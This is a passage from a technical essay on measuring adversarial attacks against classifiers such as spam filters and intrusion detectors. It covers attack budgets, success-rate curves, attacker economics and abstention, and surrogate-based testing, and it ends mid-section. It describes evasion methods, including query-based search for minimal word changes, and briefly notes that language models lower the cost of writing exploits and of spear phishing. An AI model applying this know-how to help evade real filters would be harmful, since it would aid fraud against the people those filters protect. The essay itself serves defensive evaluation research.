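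At a budget of 0.1, repairing the altered records that broke these rules cut the success rate of a one-step attack from 63.7% to 51.5%. It cut the success rate of a stronger attack that takes many small steps from 74.6% to 58.8%. An attack that searches only among valid records might do better than the repaired attacks, but the researchers leave that for future work.

A record that obeys all the rules may still be unrealistic. The researchers describe two stricter checks, which test whether the record resembles real traffic and whether anyone could reconstruct the underlying network events from it.

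In the automotive study, the researchers applied the constraints during the search. They changed only the packets that the intruder had injected, and after every step they rounded each value to one that a real packet can carry. The search could therefore adjust to these limits as it went, instead of losing some of its progress to a repair at the end.

Even valid traffic may no longer be an attack. In one of the automotive tests, the intruder gradually moves a signal to a false value. The search often moved the signal back to almost exactly what the car would have sent normally. The detector passed these packets, but they would have had practically no effect on the car.

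Time can also limit an attacker. Packets in a car follow one another so quickly that an intruder could hardly calculate changes to them as they arrive. The researchers therefore tested whether an intruder could prepare a sequence of packets and wait for a suitable moment to send it. This worked well for two of the 12 message types they studied, with a 95% success rate when the preceding traffic closely matched the original. The other ten offered few suitable moments. The researchers used only sequences that had already evaded detection completely, so the 95% is not a success rate over all attacks.

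### Plotting success against budget

The tester now runs the attacks at several budgets and plots the success rate at each. Wittel and Wu's results for SpamBayes show why one budget is not enough:

| Words added | Dictionary words: passed | Dictionary words: unsure | Common words: passed | Common words: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 0% | 6.3% | 0% | 22.8% |
| 50 | 0% | 51.6% | 0% | 98.4% |
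| 100 | 0% | 97.8% | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| 200 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 300 | 82.9% | 17.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 85.8% | 14.2% | 100% | 0% |

At 50 words neither attack got any copy labelled legitimate, and at 300 words both worked most of the time. Testing only one of these budgets would have hidden how much better the common words were. How "unsure" verdicts are counted matters most in the middle of the range. With 50 common words, the success rate is zero if "unsure" verdicts count as catches and 98.4% if they count as misses.

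The operating point has to stay the same along the whole curve. Biggio and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then plotted the share of malicious files it missed as the limit rose from 0 to 50 added keywords. The curve starts at the ordinary false negative rate and rises more slowly for a more secure detector.

The curve can also show that an attack is failing. A spammer who may add 100 words can choose to add only 50, so the best result for each message cannot get worse as the budget grows. If the curve falls, the search is making larger changes than it should. A curve that levels off early is also suspicious, though there may be a good reason, such as a rule that the attacker can add content but not remove it.

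Some researchers reduce the curve to its average height, which can mislead if the attacks were tested over different budget ranges. *Protocol-Aware Auditing* reports averages before repair of 64.1% for the one-step attack and 52.9% for the stronger attack, although the stronger attack did better at a budget of 0.1. The one-step attack was tested at budgets up to 0.3 and the stronger one only up to 0.1, so the one-step average includes larger changes.

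### The average effort needed to evade

A tester can measure how much each attack has to change a message before it passes, instead of fixing the budget and measuring how many attacks succeed. Suppose the filter has blocked ten messages. Nine of them would pass with 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 20 added words, and the tenth fails even with 50, the tester's limit. The success rate is 50% at a budget of five words, 70% at ten and 90% at 20. The median effort is between five and six words, where the success rate crosses 50%.

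If every message passes eventually, the mean effort also follows from the curve:

mean effort = Σ [1 − S(b)], summed over b = 0, 1, 2, …

S(b) is the success rate with a budget of b words. A message that needs five words is still blocked at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it adds five to the total before averaging.

The mean is harder to interpret when some messages never pass. In the example, the nine that do pass need seven words on average. If a better filter also stopped the two messages that needed 12 and 20 words, the remaining seven would need only 4.4 on average, so the better filter would appear easier to evade. The median avoids this problem as long as at least half of the messages pass. Otherwise the tester can report only that the median is above the limit.

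A weak attack distorts this measure as well, because it may find a way through with 20 words when five would have been enough. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, showed that a tester can limit this error for filters that add up a weight for each word present. The attacker needs the spam message, one message that passes, and the ability to get verdicts from the filter.

The attacker starts with the message that passes and lists every word in which it differs from the spam. These differences are the changes that would turn the spam into something the filter accepts. The attacker then shortens the list in two ways:

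1. Drop any change without which the message still passes.
2. Replace any two changes with a single new one, if the message still passes.

When neither step is possible, any two changes on the list outweigh any single change not on it, so the list is less than twice as long as the shortest one that works. If the method finds a list of 20 changes, no attacker can get that message through with ten or fewer. This guarantee holds only if every change is equally undesirable to the attacker, and it does not extend to filters that combine words in more complicated ways.

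Lowd and Meek tried the method on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters. They recorded the median and maximum number of changes, the ratio of changes to the smallest number possible, and the number of queries. The filters used more than 250,000 features, but an attacker who could change only 1,000 English words did almost as well as one who could change 23,000. Recording queries as well as changes is good practice, because a short list of changes is of little use to a spammer who cannot make enough queries to find it.

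### Repeated tries

A spammer whose message is blocked can try again. Most filters always give the same message the same verdict, so the spammer has to change something, such as the random padding. With 200 dictionary words, 26.9% of Wittel and Wu's copies passed SpamBayes. If a spammer sent ten copies of that advertisement, each with newly drawn words, the chance that at least one would pass is about 96%. In general, if each try succeeds independently with probability p:

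chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Some filters, such as the randomised forests that Yang and Chen tested, make random choices when they classify a message. An attacker may get past such a filter by sending the same message again. If each try has an independent 0.1 probability of passing, at least one of ten tries succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time, and at least one of 29 succeeds 95% of the time. These figures assume that a failure doesn't stop the attacker from trying again. A spammer who loses an account with each failure may not make ten tries.

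The formula applies to a single message, and putting the average rate for a whole test into it can give the wrong answer. In each of these invented cases, 10% of single tries succeed:

| How the chances differ between messages | Success per try | Success per message within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every message has a 10% chance on each try | 10% | 65% |
| Half the messages have a 20% chance, the rest have none | 10% | 45% |
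| One message in ten always passes, the rest never do | 10% | 10% |

To tell these cases apart, the tester has to send each message several times and record the results by message. The tester should also space the tries as a real attacker would. If the filter makes its random choices once a day, ten identical copies sent on the same morning all get the same verdict.

The attack determines whether the success rate per try or per message matters more. Someone who wants one particular employee to open a malicious file needs only one email to arrive, so the relevant figure is the success rate per message within the number of tries the attacker can make. For a bulk mailer who sends one copy to each of a million addresses, the rate per try is the share of inboxes reached. Papers should state which rate they report and, if it is per message, how many tries the attacker had.

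## Why an attacker holds back an attack

Testers usually launch every attack they have prepared, even those unlikely to succeed. A real attacker spends money on each launch and may lose more if caught. Someone who attacks for money will therefore hold back an attack that would cost more on average than it earned.

### The break-even success rate

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* puts this decision into a formula. Let p be the probability that the attack gets past the filter, R the reward if it does, L the loss if it doesn't, and C the cost of launching it, which the attacker pays either way. Then:

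expected payoff = pR − (1 − p)L − C

Sending nothing has a payoff of zero, so attacking pays only if the expected payoff is above zero. Collecting the terms with p gives p(R + L) > C + L, or:

p > (C + L) / (R + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. If the chance of success is lower than this, the attacker does better by abstaining.

In an invented example, a bulk spammer earns 1 unit from a message that passes the filter, loses nothing when one is blocked, and pays 0.001 to send each message. The break-even success rate is 0.1%, so the spammer should send any message with a better chance than that of passing. In a second invented example, an intruder gains 100 units from a break-in, loses 50 if the detector catches the attempt, and spends 5 on each attempt. The break-even rate is then 55/150, or about 37%. An attempt with a 30% chance of success would lose the intruder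 10 units on average, and one with a 50% chance would earn 20.

Without the penalty, the intruder's break-even rate would be only 5%. Even a small penalty would make a large difference to the spammer:

| Spammer's loss when the filter blocks a message | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 50% |

C excludes what the attacker has already spent, for example on building a surrogate model. An intruder who has paid 300 units for tools should still launch an attempt with an expected payoff of 20, because the 300 can't be recovered by holding back. But buying the tools makes sense only if the intruder expects to make at least 15 such attempts. An attacker can therefore give up either before preparing any attacks or before launching a particular one.

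The model in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* applies one success rate to everything the attacker could send, so the attacker launches all of it or none. Attackers who can tell good chances from bad ones can be more selective. Suppose the intruder has five opportunities, with success chances of 5%, 20%, 35%, 50% and 80%. An intruder who knows each chance launches only the last two, which earn 85 units in total. An intruder who knows only that the average chance is 38%, just above break-even, launches all five and earns 10, because the other three lose 75.

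Attackers can act only on their estimate of p, so choosing which attacks to hold back takes good predictions. This is one reason to build a surrogate. An intruder with a poor surrogate will hold back some attacks that would have passed and launch others that fail.

### Sending it anyway, sending less and sending nothing

An attacker with poor odds has other choices besides abstaining. Suppose the same intruder's usual break-in has only a 20% chance of passing the detector. Disguising it would double the chance but cost another 10 units. Stealing one file instead of the whole database would bring in only 30 units but attract less attention. The penalty for getting caught is 50 in every case:

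| Option | Chance of passing | Reward | Cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the usual attack unmodified | 20% | 100 | 5 | −25 |
| Disguise the usual attack | 40% | 100 | 15 | −5 |
| Launch a weaker attack | 80% | 30 | 5 | +9 |
| Launch nothing | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The intruder steals the single file. If the owner improved the detector until even that theft had only a 50% chance of success, the payoff would drop to −15 and the intruder would not attack. Only the second case is abstention, because the smaller theft is still an attempt, although it does less harm.

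Some models of a rational attacker do not include abstention. In *Adversarial classification*, the spammer knows exactly how the filter works and looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get a blocked message through. The spammer makes those changes only if they cost less than the extra amount the message would earn by getting through. Otherwise the spammer still attempts the attack by sending the message unchanged, and the filter blocks it.

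The difference matters because blocked messages cost this spammer something. Suppose a message earns 1 unit if it passes and loses 0.2 if the filter blocks it, a difference of 1.2:

| Cost of the cheapest disguise | Rule in *Adversarial classification* | Payoff | Best choice if the spammer may send nothing | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Send disguised | +0.5 | Send disguised | +0.5 |
| 1.1 | Send disguised | −0.1 | Send nothing | 0 |
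| 1.5 | Send unchanged | −0.2 | Send nothing | 0 |

In the middle row, the spammer spends more on the disguise than the message can earn, to avoid the penalty for being blocked. A spammer who could choose not to send the message would never do that. Without this penalty, sending a message that was sure to be blocked would be free in this model, so the spammer would have no reason to hold it back.

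*Adversarial classification* also gives a quick test for messages that are not worth disguising. Suppose a message scores 6 points above the threshold, and the most efficient change available lowers the score by 2 points per unit of cost. Any disguise must then cost at least 3 units, which is more than the 1.2 the spammer could gain from it. In this model, the spammer therefore tends to send the most blatant spam undisguised, but would not send it at all if abstaining were an option.

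### What getting caught can cost

The penalty L is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, because it depends on what the defender does after catching an attack.

The most common penalty is probably a blocked address or account. Suppose a spammer pays $1 for an email account, earns a tenth of a cent from each message that passes the filter, and has no other costs. If the provider closes the account at the first message it catches, the break-even success rate is 99.9%. If the provider uses the same filter but waits until it has caught 10,000 messages, each caught message costs the spammer a hundredth of a cent, and the break-even rate is about 9%.

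Blocking does not always do an attacker much harm. In 2008 a team of computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam, and checked its machines against a large public blacklist. Of about 41,000 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Of those, 77% were already on it before the team saw them receive any orders to send spam. The rest appeared on it a median of an hour and a half after receiving their orders. Storm's operators either thought that blocked machines were still worth using or didn't check whether they were blocked.

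An intruder can lose an exploit, a working method of attacking through a particular vulnerability. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculated what an exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another. They assumed an unlimited supply of equally attractive victims. Each theft brings in some expected loot, minus the expected fine, and may also expose the exploit, after which the software's maker fixes the vulnerability. If each theft has a 10% chance of exposing it, the exploit lasts for 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 thefts on average. In general:

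value of the exploit = (expected loot − expected fine) / chance of exposure per theft

Doubling the chance that an exploit is exposed halves its value, even if the defenders never convict an attacker or stop an attack in progress.

A successful theft can also expose an exploit, so part of this loss belongs in C instead of L in the payoff formula. The thief may still attack despite this risk. In Schechter and Smith's model, the thief robs the next victim whenever the expected loot exceeds the expected fine, since an unused exploit earns nothing. Waiting makes sense if a better target is coming. Suppose an intruder plans to use an exploit next month in an attack with an expected payoff of 100 units. Using it on a small firm today would earn 4 units but carry a 10% risk of exposing it, which is an expected loss of 10 units, so the intruder should wait. If both targets were available today, the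 intruder would attack the valuable one first and then, if the exploit survived, the small firm.

A thief who is detected may also lose the proceeds of other attacks. Schechter and Smith model a second thief who attacks many systems at once and loses all the loot if any attack goes wrong. Suppose every system holds the same loot and each target adds one percentage point to the risk of losing everything. The expected profit from n targets is then n × (1 − 0.01n) times the loot from one, which is highest at 50 targets. A thief with 1,000 vulnerable targets would leave 950 alone, although each would be profitable on its own.

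Failed attacks also help the defender detect later ones. For example, SpamBayes let through fewer of Wittel and Wu's padded advertisements after it was trained on the original advertisement. Better detection also hurts other spammers who send similar messages, but a spammer who cares only about personal profit will ignore their losses. The loss that affects an individual attacker's decision is therefore smaller than the loss to attackers as a group.

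Scammers who have to correspond with their victims can lose time. Heitzenrater, Taylor and Simpson (2015), in *When the Winning Move is Not to Play*, model a scammer who chooses between sending an email and not engaging at all. A reply from a gullible recipient brings in money, while a reply from a wary one wastes effort that the scammer could have spent on someone else. The scammer should send the email only if:

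cost of sending ≤ gain − q × (gain + cost of a wasted reply)

where q is the probability that the recipient is wary. This is the same rule as before, with p equal to 1 − q and the wasted reply as the loss. People who deliberately string scammers along therefore raise the break-even rate. "Success" in this model means finding a gullible recipient, so the scammer may hold back even if every email gets past the filter.

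### Not knowing whom to attack

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that attackers have false positives, just as filters do. An attacker's false positive is a target that takes effort to attack and yields nothing. If there are too many of these, the attacker also has to leave most of the worthwhile targets alone, because the attacker can't see any difference between the worthwhile targets and the others.

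*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), also by Herley, gives two numerical examples. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else, and few signs are that informative. In the second example, one person in 100,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in ten. Under Herley's illustrative method of choosing targets, the attacker could then profitably go after fewer than 1% of the worthwhile victims.

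A company may see few attacks because attackers do not know how valuable it is, rather than because its filter works. If a criminal later buys a list of companies that pay ransoms, attacks could increase without any change in the filter.

### What real attackers earn and spend

Spam is the best-documented case. Researchers who infiltrated the Storm botnet redirected some of its pharmacy advertisements to a harmless copy of the shop. Almost 350 million emails sent over 26 days led to 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700. The shop would probably have taken half of that, leaving the spammer the rest. Hiring someone to send the emails, at the going rate of a little under $80 per million, would have cost more than $25,000, or about 20 times the spammer's share.

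If sales rise in proportion to the number of emails that reach inboxes, a spammer paying that price would have had to get 20 times as many through to break even. If more than 5% were already getting through, even a perfect disguise would not have made the campaign profitable. A spammer who had to rent a botnet should therefore have sent nothing.

The Storm botnet kept sending spam. The team suggested that its operators were probably selling the drugs themselves, so their main cost was a few programmers' time. If that is right, the same messages were worth sending for one spammer and not for another purely because their costs (C) differed. The figures are rough because they come from only 28 purchases in one campaign.

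*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide from spam. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites a figure of tens of millions for the spammers alone. Rao and Reiley put the cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the revenue. Anyone who estimates the attacker's reward, R, from victims' losses could therefore set it far too high and conclude that spammers would tolerate much worse odds than they would.

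Even a successful attack may be hard to turn into money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A thief with a stolen bank password therefore needs a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on by a method the bank can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice. A thief with 1,000 stolen passwords and ten mules can use about 20 passwords and must hold back the rest, even if the bank's fraud detector would miss every theft. An attacker with a shortage like this will choose the best opportunities and skip others, even if they are above the break-even rate.

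Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why so many careless internet users come to no harm. About a fifth of users choose a pet's name or an important date as a password, and most of them get away with it. They argue that someone who attacks a large population earns the average return and can't pick out the easy victims in advance. In their example, an attacker who knew the names of users' dogs might get into an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth. Criminals therefore don't use the method, so even the people it would have worked on are safe from it.

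This is only indirect evidence for the theory of abstention, because fraud checks at the banks and competition among criminals for the same victims would also keep the harm down. Florêncio and Herley include both in their explanation. Their argument is also about whole methods of attack, so a criminal who gives up guessing dogs' names has not necessarily weighed the chances of any single attempt.

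Direct evidence is scarce because mail servers and network sensors can't record attacks that nobody launched. Malware writers who keep altering a program until no public scanner flags it are probably the clearest example, since they hold back each version that gets flagged. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market to study the trade in attack tools, because the factors behind attackers' economic decisions were still unclear and unquantified. In most models, the values of R, L and C are still the modeller's guesses.

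### Cheaper attacks through AI

Language models reduce the cost of preparing an attack. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, describes a simple model by Carlini and colleagues from 2025:

value = profit per exploit × number of victims − cost of finding the vulnerability and writing the exploit

Suppose a little-known program has 500 users and an attacker could make $10 from each, or $5,000 in all. Nobody will write an exploit that costs $20,000 to develop, but somebody probably will if a language model cuts the cost to $500. Carlini and colleagues conclude that attackers will move beyond the most popular software to thousands of niche programs that were not worth attacking before.

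In this model, AI lowers the cost of preparing an attack. The break-even formula leaves out that cost, which affects whether an attacker ever has an attack to launch. But cheaper preparation should also lower L, because losing an exploit matters less when a replacement costs $500. If this cut the invented intruder's penalty from 50 units to 5, the break-even success rate would fall from 37% to under 10%, and many attempts that were too risky before would become worth making.

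AI could also change which attacks an attacker can carry out in bulk. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, such as ordinary spam, from attacks whose cost grows in proportion to the number of victims. Spear phishing emails, which might mention the recipient's colleagues and current projects, have been the second kind because someone had to research each recipient. A language model can do much of that work, so spear phishing may become as scalable as ordinary spam, with a break-even rate close to zero.

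Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix vulnerabilities sooner. By Schechter and Smith's formula, doubling the chance that an exploit is discovered each time it is used halves its value. The model lucavauda describes leaves out this response by defenders, so it gives an idea of which targets become worth attacking but not of how many more attacks there will be.

### Whether attackers nearly always attack

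*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* includes a "refrain from attacking" option but argues that attackers will rarely use it. Most of these crimes go unpunished for lack of laws, police work and forensic tools, so L is close to zero. If R is also much larger than C, the break-even success rate is close to zero, and a rational attacker will attack even when the chance of success is slight.

The point about penalties is probably right for bulk attackers. Storm's operators kept using machines that were already on a blacklist, and criminals in another country have little reason to fear arrest. It is less certain that the reward is much larger than the cost. Renting a botnet to sell drugs cost about 20 times the expected earnings. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues more generally that attacks can't be free, because if they were, spam should overwhelm all other internet traffic, and we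 would have to explain why there is so little of it.

The argument is much weaker for attacks that need a rare exploit or a lot of work on each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that an attacker who puts effort into each victim reaches far fewer people than a bulk attacker and so needs victims worth more than average. Such an attacker has a high C and may lose a valuable exploit, which are good reasons to wait for a better chance. An employee who attacks from inside a company also risks being fired and prosecuted, because the company can find them.

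An attacker may hold back some messages even when the break-even rate is very low. An attacker with an exact copy of a filter that makes no random choices knows whether each message will pass, so p is either 0 or 1. Any cost is then reason enough to hold back the messages that would fail. The "nearly always attack" conclusion depends on the model's single success rate, which gives every message the same uncertain chance of passing.

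Testing attacks in advance is worthwhile only if it saves the attacker more than it costs. If half of all attempts would fail, perfect predictions would save the invented intruder 27.5 units per opportunity, enough to justify a good deal of testing. They would save the bulk spammer only 0.0005 units per message, and if running the surrogate costs more than that, the spammer should send everything unchecked. The objection is therefore strongest for attacks that cost almost nothing to send, carry no penalty and are not worth testing in advance.

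Some attackers are not after money. Florêncio and Herley exclude people who act out of revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, and persistent attackers set on one victim. The formula still applies if R and L stand for whatever such a person cares about, but that person may be more or less willing to attack than a thief. A vandal with a grudge may keep trying at odds that no thief would accept. A spy who has spent a year inside a network undetected may pass up an attack with a 90% chance of success, because failure would end the whole operation.

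## What abstention does to the measured rate, and how to test for it

When attackers hold back, a tester has two totals to divide by: the attacks the attacker could have launched (opportunities) and the attacks actually launched (attempts). The two resulting rates are linked:

success rate per opportunity = attempt rate × success rate per attempt

The success rate per opportunity equals the attempt rate (attempts divided by opportunities) times the success rate per attempt. If an intruder launches 300 of 1,000 possible attacks and 240 go undetected, the attempt rate is 30%, the success rate per attempt is 80% and the success rate per opportunity is 24%.

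When attackers hold back the attacks most likely to fail, their success rate per attempt rises, much as a student's average rises when the teacher drops the worst mark. Their success rate per opportunity can't rise, because the number of opportunities stays at 1,000 and an attack that nobody launches can't get through.

Both rates already appear in research on transfer, in which an attacker builds an attack on one model (the surrogate) and uses it against another (the target). *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports the share of attacks fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. This is the success rate per attempt for an attacker who launches only attacks that fool the surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports the share of all inputs for which the attack fools both models, which is the same attacker's success rate per opportunity. If 400 of 1,000 attacks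 fool the surrogate and 200 of those also fool the target, the first rate is 50% and the second is 20%.

### How a better filter can get a worse score

Suppose an intruder has 1,000 opportunities and a break-even success rate of 50%. Against an undefended filter, most of the attacks have a good chance. Against a defended one, most have a poor chance:

| | Undefended filter | Defended filter |
|---|---|---|
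| Attacks with a good chance | 800 at 90% | 200 at 95% |
| Attacks with a poor chance | 200 at 20% | 800 at 10% |
| **If the intruder launches everything** | | |
| Undetected attacks | 720 + 40 = 760 | 190 + 80 = 270 |
| Success rate | 76% | 27% |
| **If the intruder abstains below 50%** | | |
| Attempts | 800 | 200 |
| Undetected attacks | 720 | 190 |
| Attempt rate | 80% | 20% |
| Success rate per attempt | 90% | 95% |
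| Success rate per opportunity | 72% | 19% |

A tester who launches every attack finds that the defence cuts the success rate from 76% to 27%. When the intruder abstains from some attacks, the defence cuts the number of undetected attacks from 720 to 190, but the success rate per attempt rises from 90% to 95%, which makes the defence look slightly harmful.

The success rate per attempt can rise even if the defence makes no attack easier. For example, the 800 good attacks on the undefended filter might consist of 200 with a 95% chance of success and 600 with an 88% chance, which average about 90%. If the defence led attackers to abandon most of the 600 but didn't affect the 200, the rate would rise towards 95% because most of the remaining attempts would be the easiest ones.

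An attacker who correctly predicts each attack's chance of success never launches one below break-even, so the expected success rate per attempt can't be below break-even. If break-even is 50%, even an excellent defence can't bring that rate down to 40%. It can only reduce the number of attempts, eventually to zero.

The filter's owner may not notice the improvement. The number of attacks caught falls from 80 to 10, but it would also fall if the filter had become worse at detecting them. The owner can't see the undetected attacks or the ones the intruder held back, and so can't tell from the logs alone which has happened.

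The outcome also depends on the break-even rate:

| Break-even rate | Undefended: per attempt | Undefended: per opportunity | Defended: per attempt | Defended: per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 76% | 27% | 27% |
| 15% | 76% | 76% | 95% | 19% |
| 50% | 90% | 72% | 95% | 19% |
| 97% | undefined | 0% | undefined | 0% |

For a bulk spammer with a break-even rate near zero, the usual test, in which every attack is launched, gives the right answer. The success rate per attempt is most misleading at a break-even rate of 15%, where the intruder still launches every attack against the undefended filter but only a fifth of them against the defended one.

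### When nobody attacks

If the attacker launches no attacks, the success rate per attempt is zero divided by zero, so *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* leaves the attack success rate undefined in this case and takes the filter's accuracy to be its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The success rate per opportunity is still defined and equals zero.

Software often needs a number for the success rate even when there were no attempts. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies classifiers that can decline to answer, and sets accuracy to zero when the classifier answers nothing. Zero is the worst possible accuracy, so a classifier gets no credit for declining every question. A tester who copied this convention for attack success rate would report a perfect filter when no attacks had been attempted, because a rate of zero is the best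 possible result for a filter.

The error gets worse when a tester averages over several runs. Suppose an intruder launches no attacks for nine days and four on the tenth, three of which succeed. Scoring the days without attacks as zero gives an average of 7.5%, though three-quarters of the attempts succeeded. The tester should instead divide total successes by total attempts over all ten days.

Having very few attempts is nearly as much of a problem as having none, because the measured success rate is imprecise. If 19 of 20 attempts succeed, the success rate is 95%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. The success rate per attempt is therefore hard to measure when a strong defence leaves few attacks worth launching, which is another reason to publish the counts.

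### Campaigns that end at the first detection

Some attackers can continue only until the filter catches them once, for example because the owner then closes the hole they were using. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success before the first detection is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. Adding these up gives:

expected successes before the first detection = p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

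For the intruder in the example, this is 0.9/0.1 = 9 against the undefended filter and 0.95/0.05 = 19 against the defended one. The defended filter allows about twice as many successful attacks per campaign, but each campaign lasts much longer. The first detection takes 10 attempts on average without the defence and 20 with it. The intruder attacks at four-fifths of opportunities without the defence and one-fifth with it, so the first detection takes an average of 12.5 opportunities without the defence and 100 with it.

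How long the campaign can last therefore decides which filter is better:

| Opportunities before the campaign must end | Expected successes, undefended | Expected successes, defended |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| No limit | 9 | 19 |

The defended filter does better up to about 63 opportunities. If the intruder gets one opportunity a week and the owner replaces the whole system every year, the defence helps. But if the intruder can wait indefinitely and never returns after being caught, the owner would suffer fewer break-ins without the defence. If the intruder can return under a new name, the success rate per opportunity is again the relevant figure, and over many campaigns 100 opportunities will produce about 72 successes without the defence and 19 with it.

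The expected number of successes is very sensitive to p when p is high. Raising p from 95% to 99% raises the number from 19 to 99. If the filter catches ten of 200 attempts, the estimate is 19, but the data are compatible with anything from about 10 to 40.

### Which figure answers which question

| Question | Figure | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the possible attacks gets through? | Success rate per opportunity | 72% | 19% |
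| How likely is a launched attack to get through? | Success rate per attempt | 90% | 95% |
| What share of attacks does the attacker hold back? | 1 − attempt rate | 20% | 80% |
| How many attacks succeed before the first detection? | p / (1 − p) | 9 | 19 |
| How many opportunities pass before the first detection? | 1 / [attempt rate × (1 − p)] | 12.5 | 100 |

An owner deciding whether the defence prevents break-ins usually needs the success rate per opportunity. An investigator who has just received the first alarm needs the number of earlier successes, because it indicates how many undetected break-ins to look for.

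Research on classifiers that may decline to answer makes the same distinction. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) contrast "selective risk", the share of answers that are wrong, with "generalized risk", the share of all cases that are answered wrongly. A patient who has received a diagnosis wants to know the selective risk, but someone comparing whole systems needs the generalized risk, because selective risk ignores the cases a system declined.

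### A test with an attacker who can abstain

A tester has to launch every attack, including those a real attacker would hold back, and then work out what would have happened if the attacker had been selective. The procedure is:

1. Divide the malicious originals into a calibration set and a test set. Each original is one opportunity.
2. Build surrogate models using only what the attacker is supposed to know, and use one of them to disguise every original.
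3. Have the other surrogates score each disguised attack for its chance of passing.
4. Choose the cut-off on the calibration set, then leave it alone.
5. Launch every attack in the test set against the real filter and record the verdicts.
6. Sort the test attacks by score. For every possible cut-off, plot the success rate per attempt against the attempt rate, and mark the cut-off from step 4.

The scoring in step 3 follows Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They score attacks on separate surrogates because nearly every attack fools the model it was made on. In one experiment, 98% of the altered images fooled the surrogate they were made on, but only about 20% fooled a target of the same design. Their score is the average drop in the other surrogates' confidence in the right answer. Counting how many surrogates an attack fools would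 be too coarse, since three surrogates allow only four scores.

The cut-off should be the score at which an attack's own chance of passing equals the break-even rate. A common mistake would be to use the average chance of all attacks above the cut-off. Against the undefended filter in the example, an intruder who launches every attack succeeds 76% of the time on average, well above break-even, but the last 200 attacks succeed only 20% of the time and lose money.

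The attacker needs some verdicts to learn what the scores mean. If the attacker can't query the real filter, the verdicts in the calibration set must come from a stand-in, such as another surrogate. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors of faked images, sets a rule for this case. The researchers use only the surrogates to guide their choices, and they evaluate the target once, after fixing the final version, without using the result to improve the attack. Choosing the cut-off on the test set would break this rule and count luck as skill. The cut-off that looks best does so partly because it happens to fall just below a run of successes.

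Levy and colleagues call the height of the curve "transferability at k", the success rate of the k attacks with the highest scores. At the right-hand end of the curve, k includes every attack, so its height is the ordinary attack success rate. They recommend judging a model by its results against the top k, since a real attacker would pick the best attacks.

Two reference lines help in reading the curve. An attacker who picks at random has the same expected success rate at every attempt rate. One who predicts every outcome perfectly launches all the successful attacks before any of the others. If s is the success rate when everything is launched, the perfect attacker's success rate per attempt, as Rabanser and Papernot show for classifiers, is 100% up to an attempt rate of s and s divided by the attempt rate after that. For the defended filter in the example, s is 27%:

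| Attempt rate | Undefended filter, intruder in the example | Defended filter, random choice | Defended filter, intruder in the example | Defended filter, perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 27% | 95% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 27% | 44% | 54% |
| 80% | 90% | 27% | 31% | 34% |
| 100% | 76% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The intruder in the example knows each attack's chance of success but not its outcome, so the curve lies a little below that of an intruder who knows every outcome in advance. The example's intruder does slightly better against the defended filter than against the undefended one when launching only a fifth of the attacks, but far worse when launching half. Measuring at only one of these fractions would miss the other result.

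Summarising the whole curve by its average height gives too much weight to the few attacks with the highest scores, because they count towards the success rate at every cut-off. With 1,000 attacks, the top one counts about 11 times as much as the one in the middle. Traub and colleagues found that the equivalent average for classifiers can get worse when the classifier improves. They recommend averaging the generalized risk instead, which for attacks means averaging the success rate per opportunity, so that the top attack counts only twice as much as the middle one.

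An attacker with several disguises for the same message can also use the scores to pick the best one before deciding whether to send it. Unlike abstention, choosing a better disguise raises the success rate per opportunity. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tests defences against misleading strings of text. One defence reduced attack success by 22% when the attacker used a single string per item, but by only 3% when the attacker could use whichever of 34 strings worked best. That attacker knew every outcome in advance, so the 3% is close to a worst case. A tester should use the surrogates' scores to choose the disguise, then use the chosen version's score to decide whether to launch.

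### How prediction errors weaken selection

The intruder in the example could tell the good attacks from the poor ones without error. Suppose instead that a surrogate sorts them into two piles and puts only some of each group in the right pile. The intruder knows how reliable the surrogate is and launches a pile only if its average chance is above 50%:

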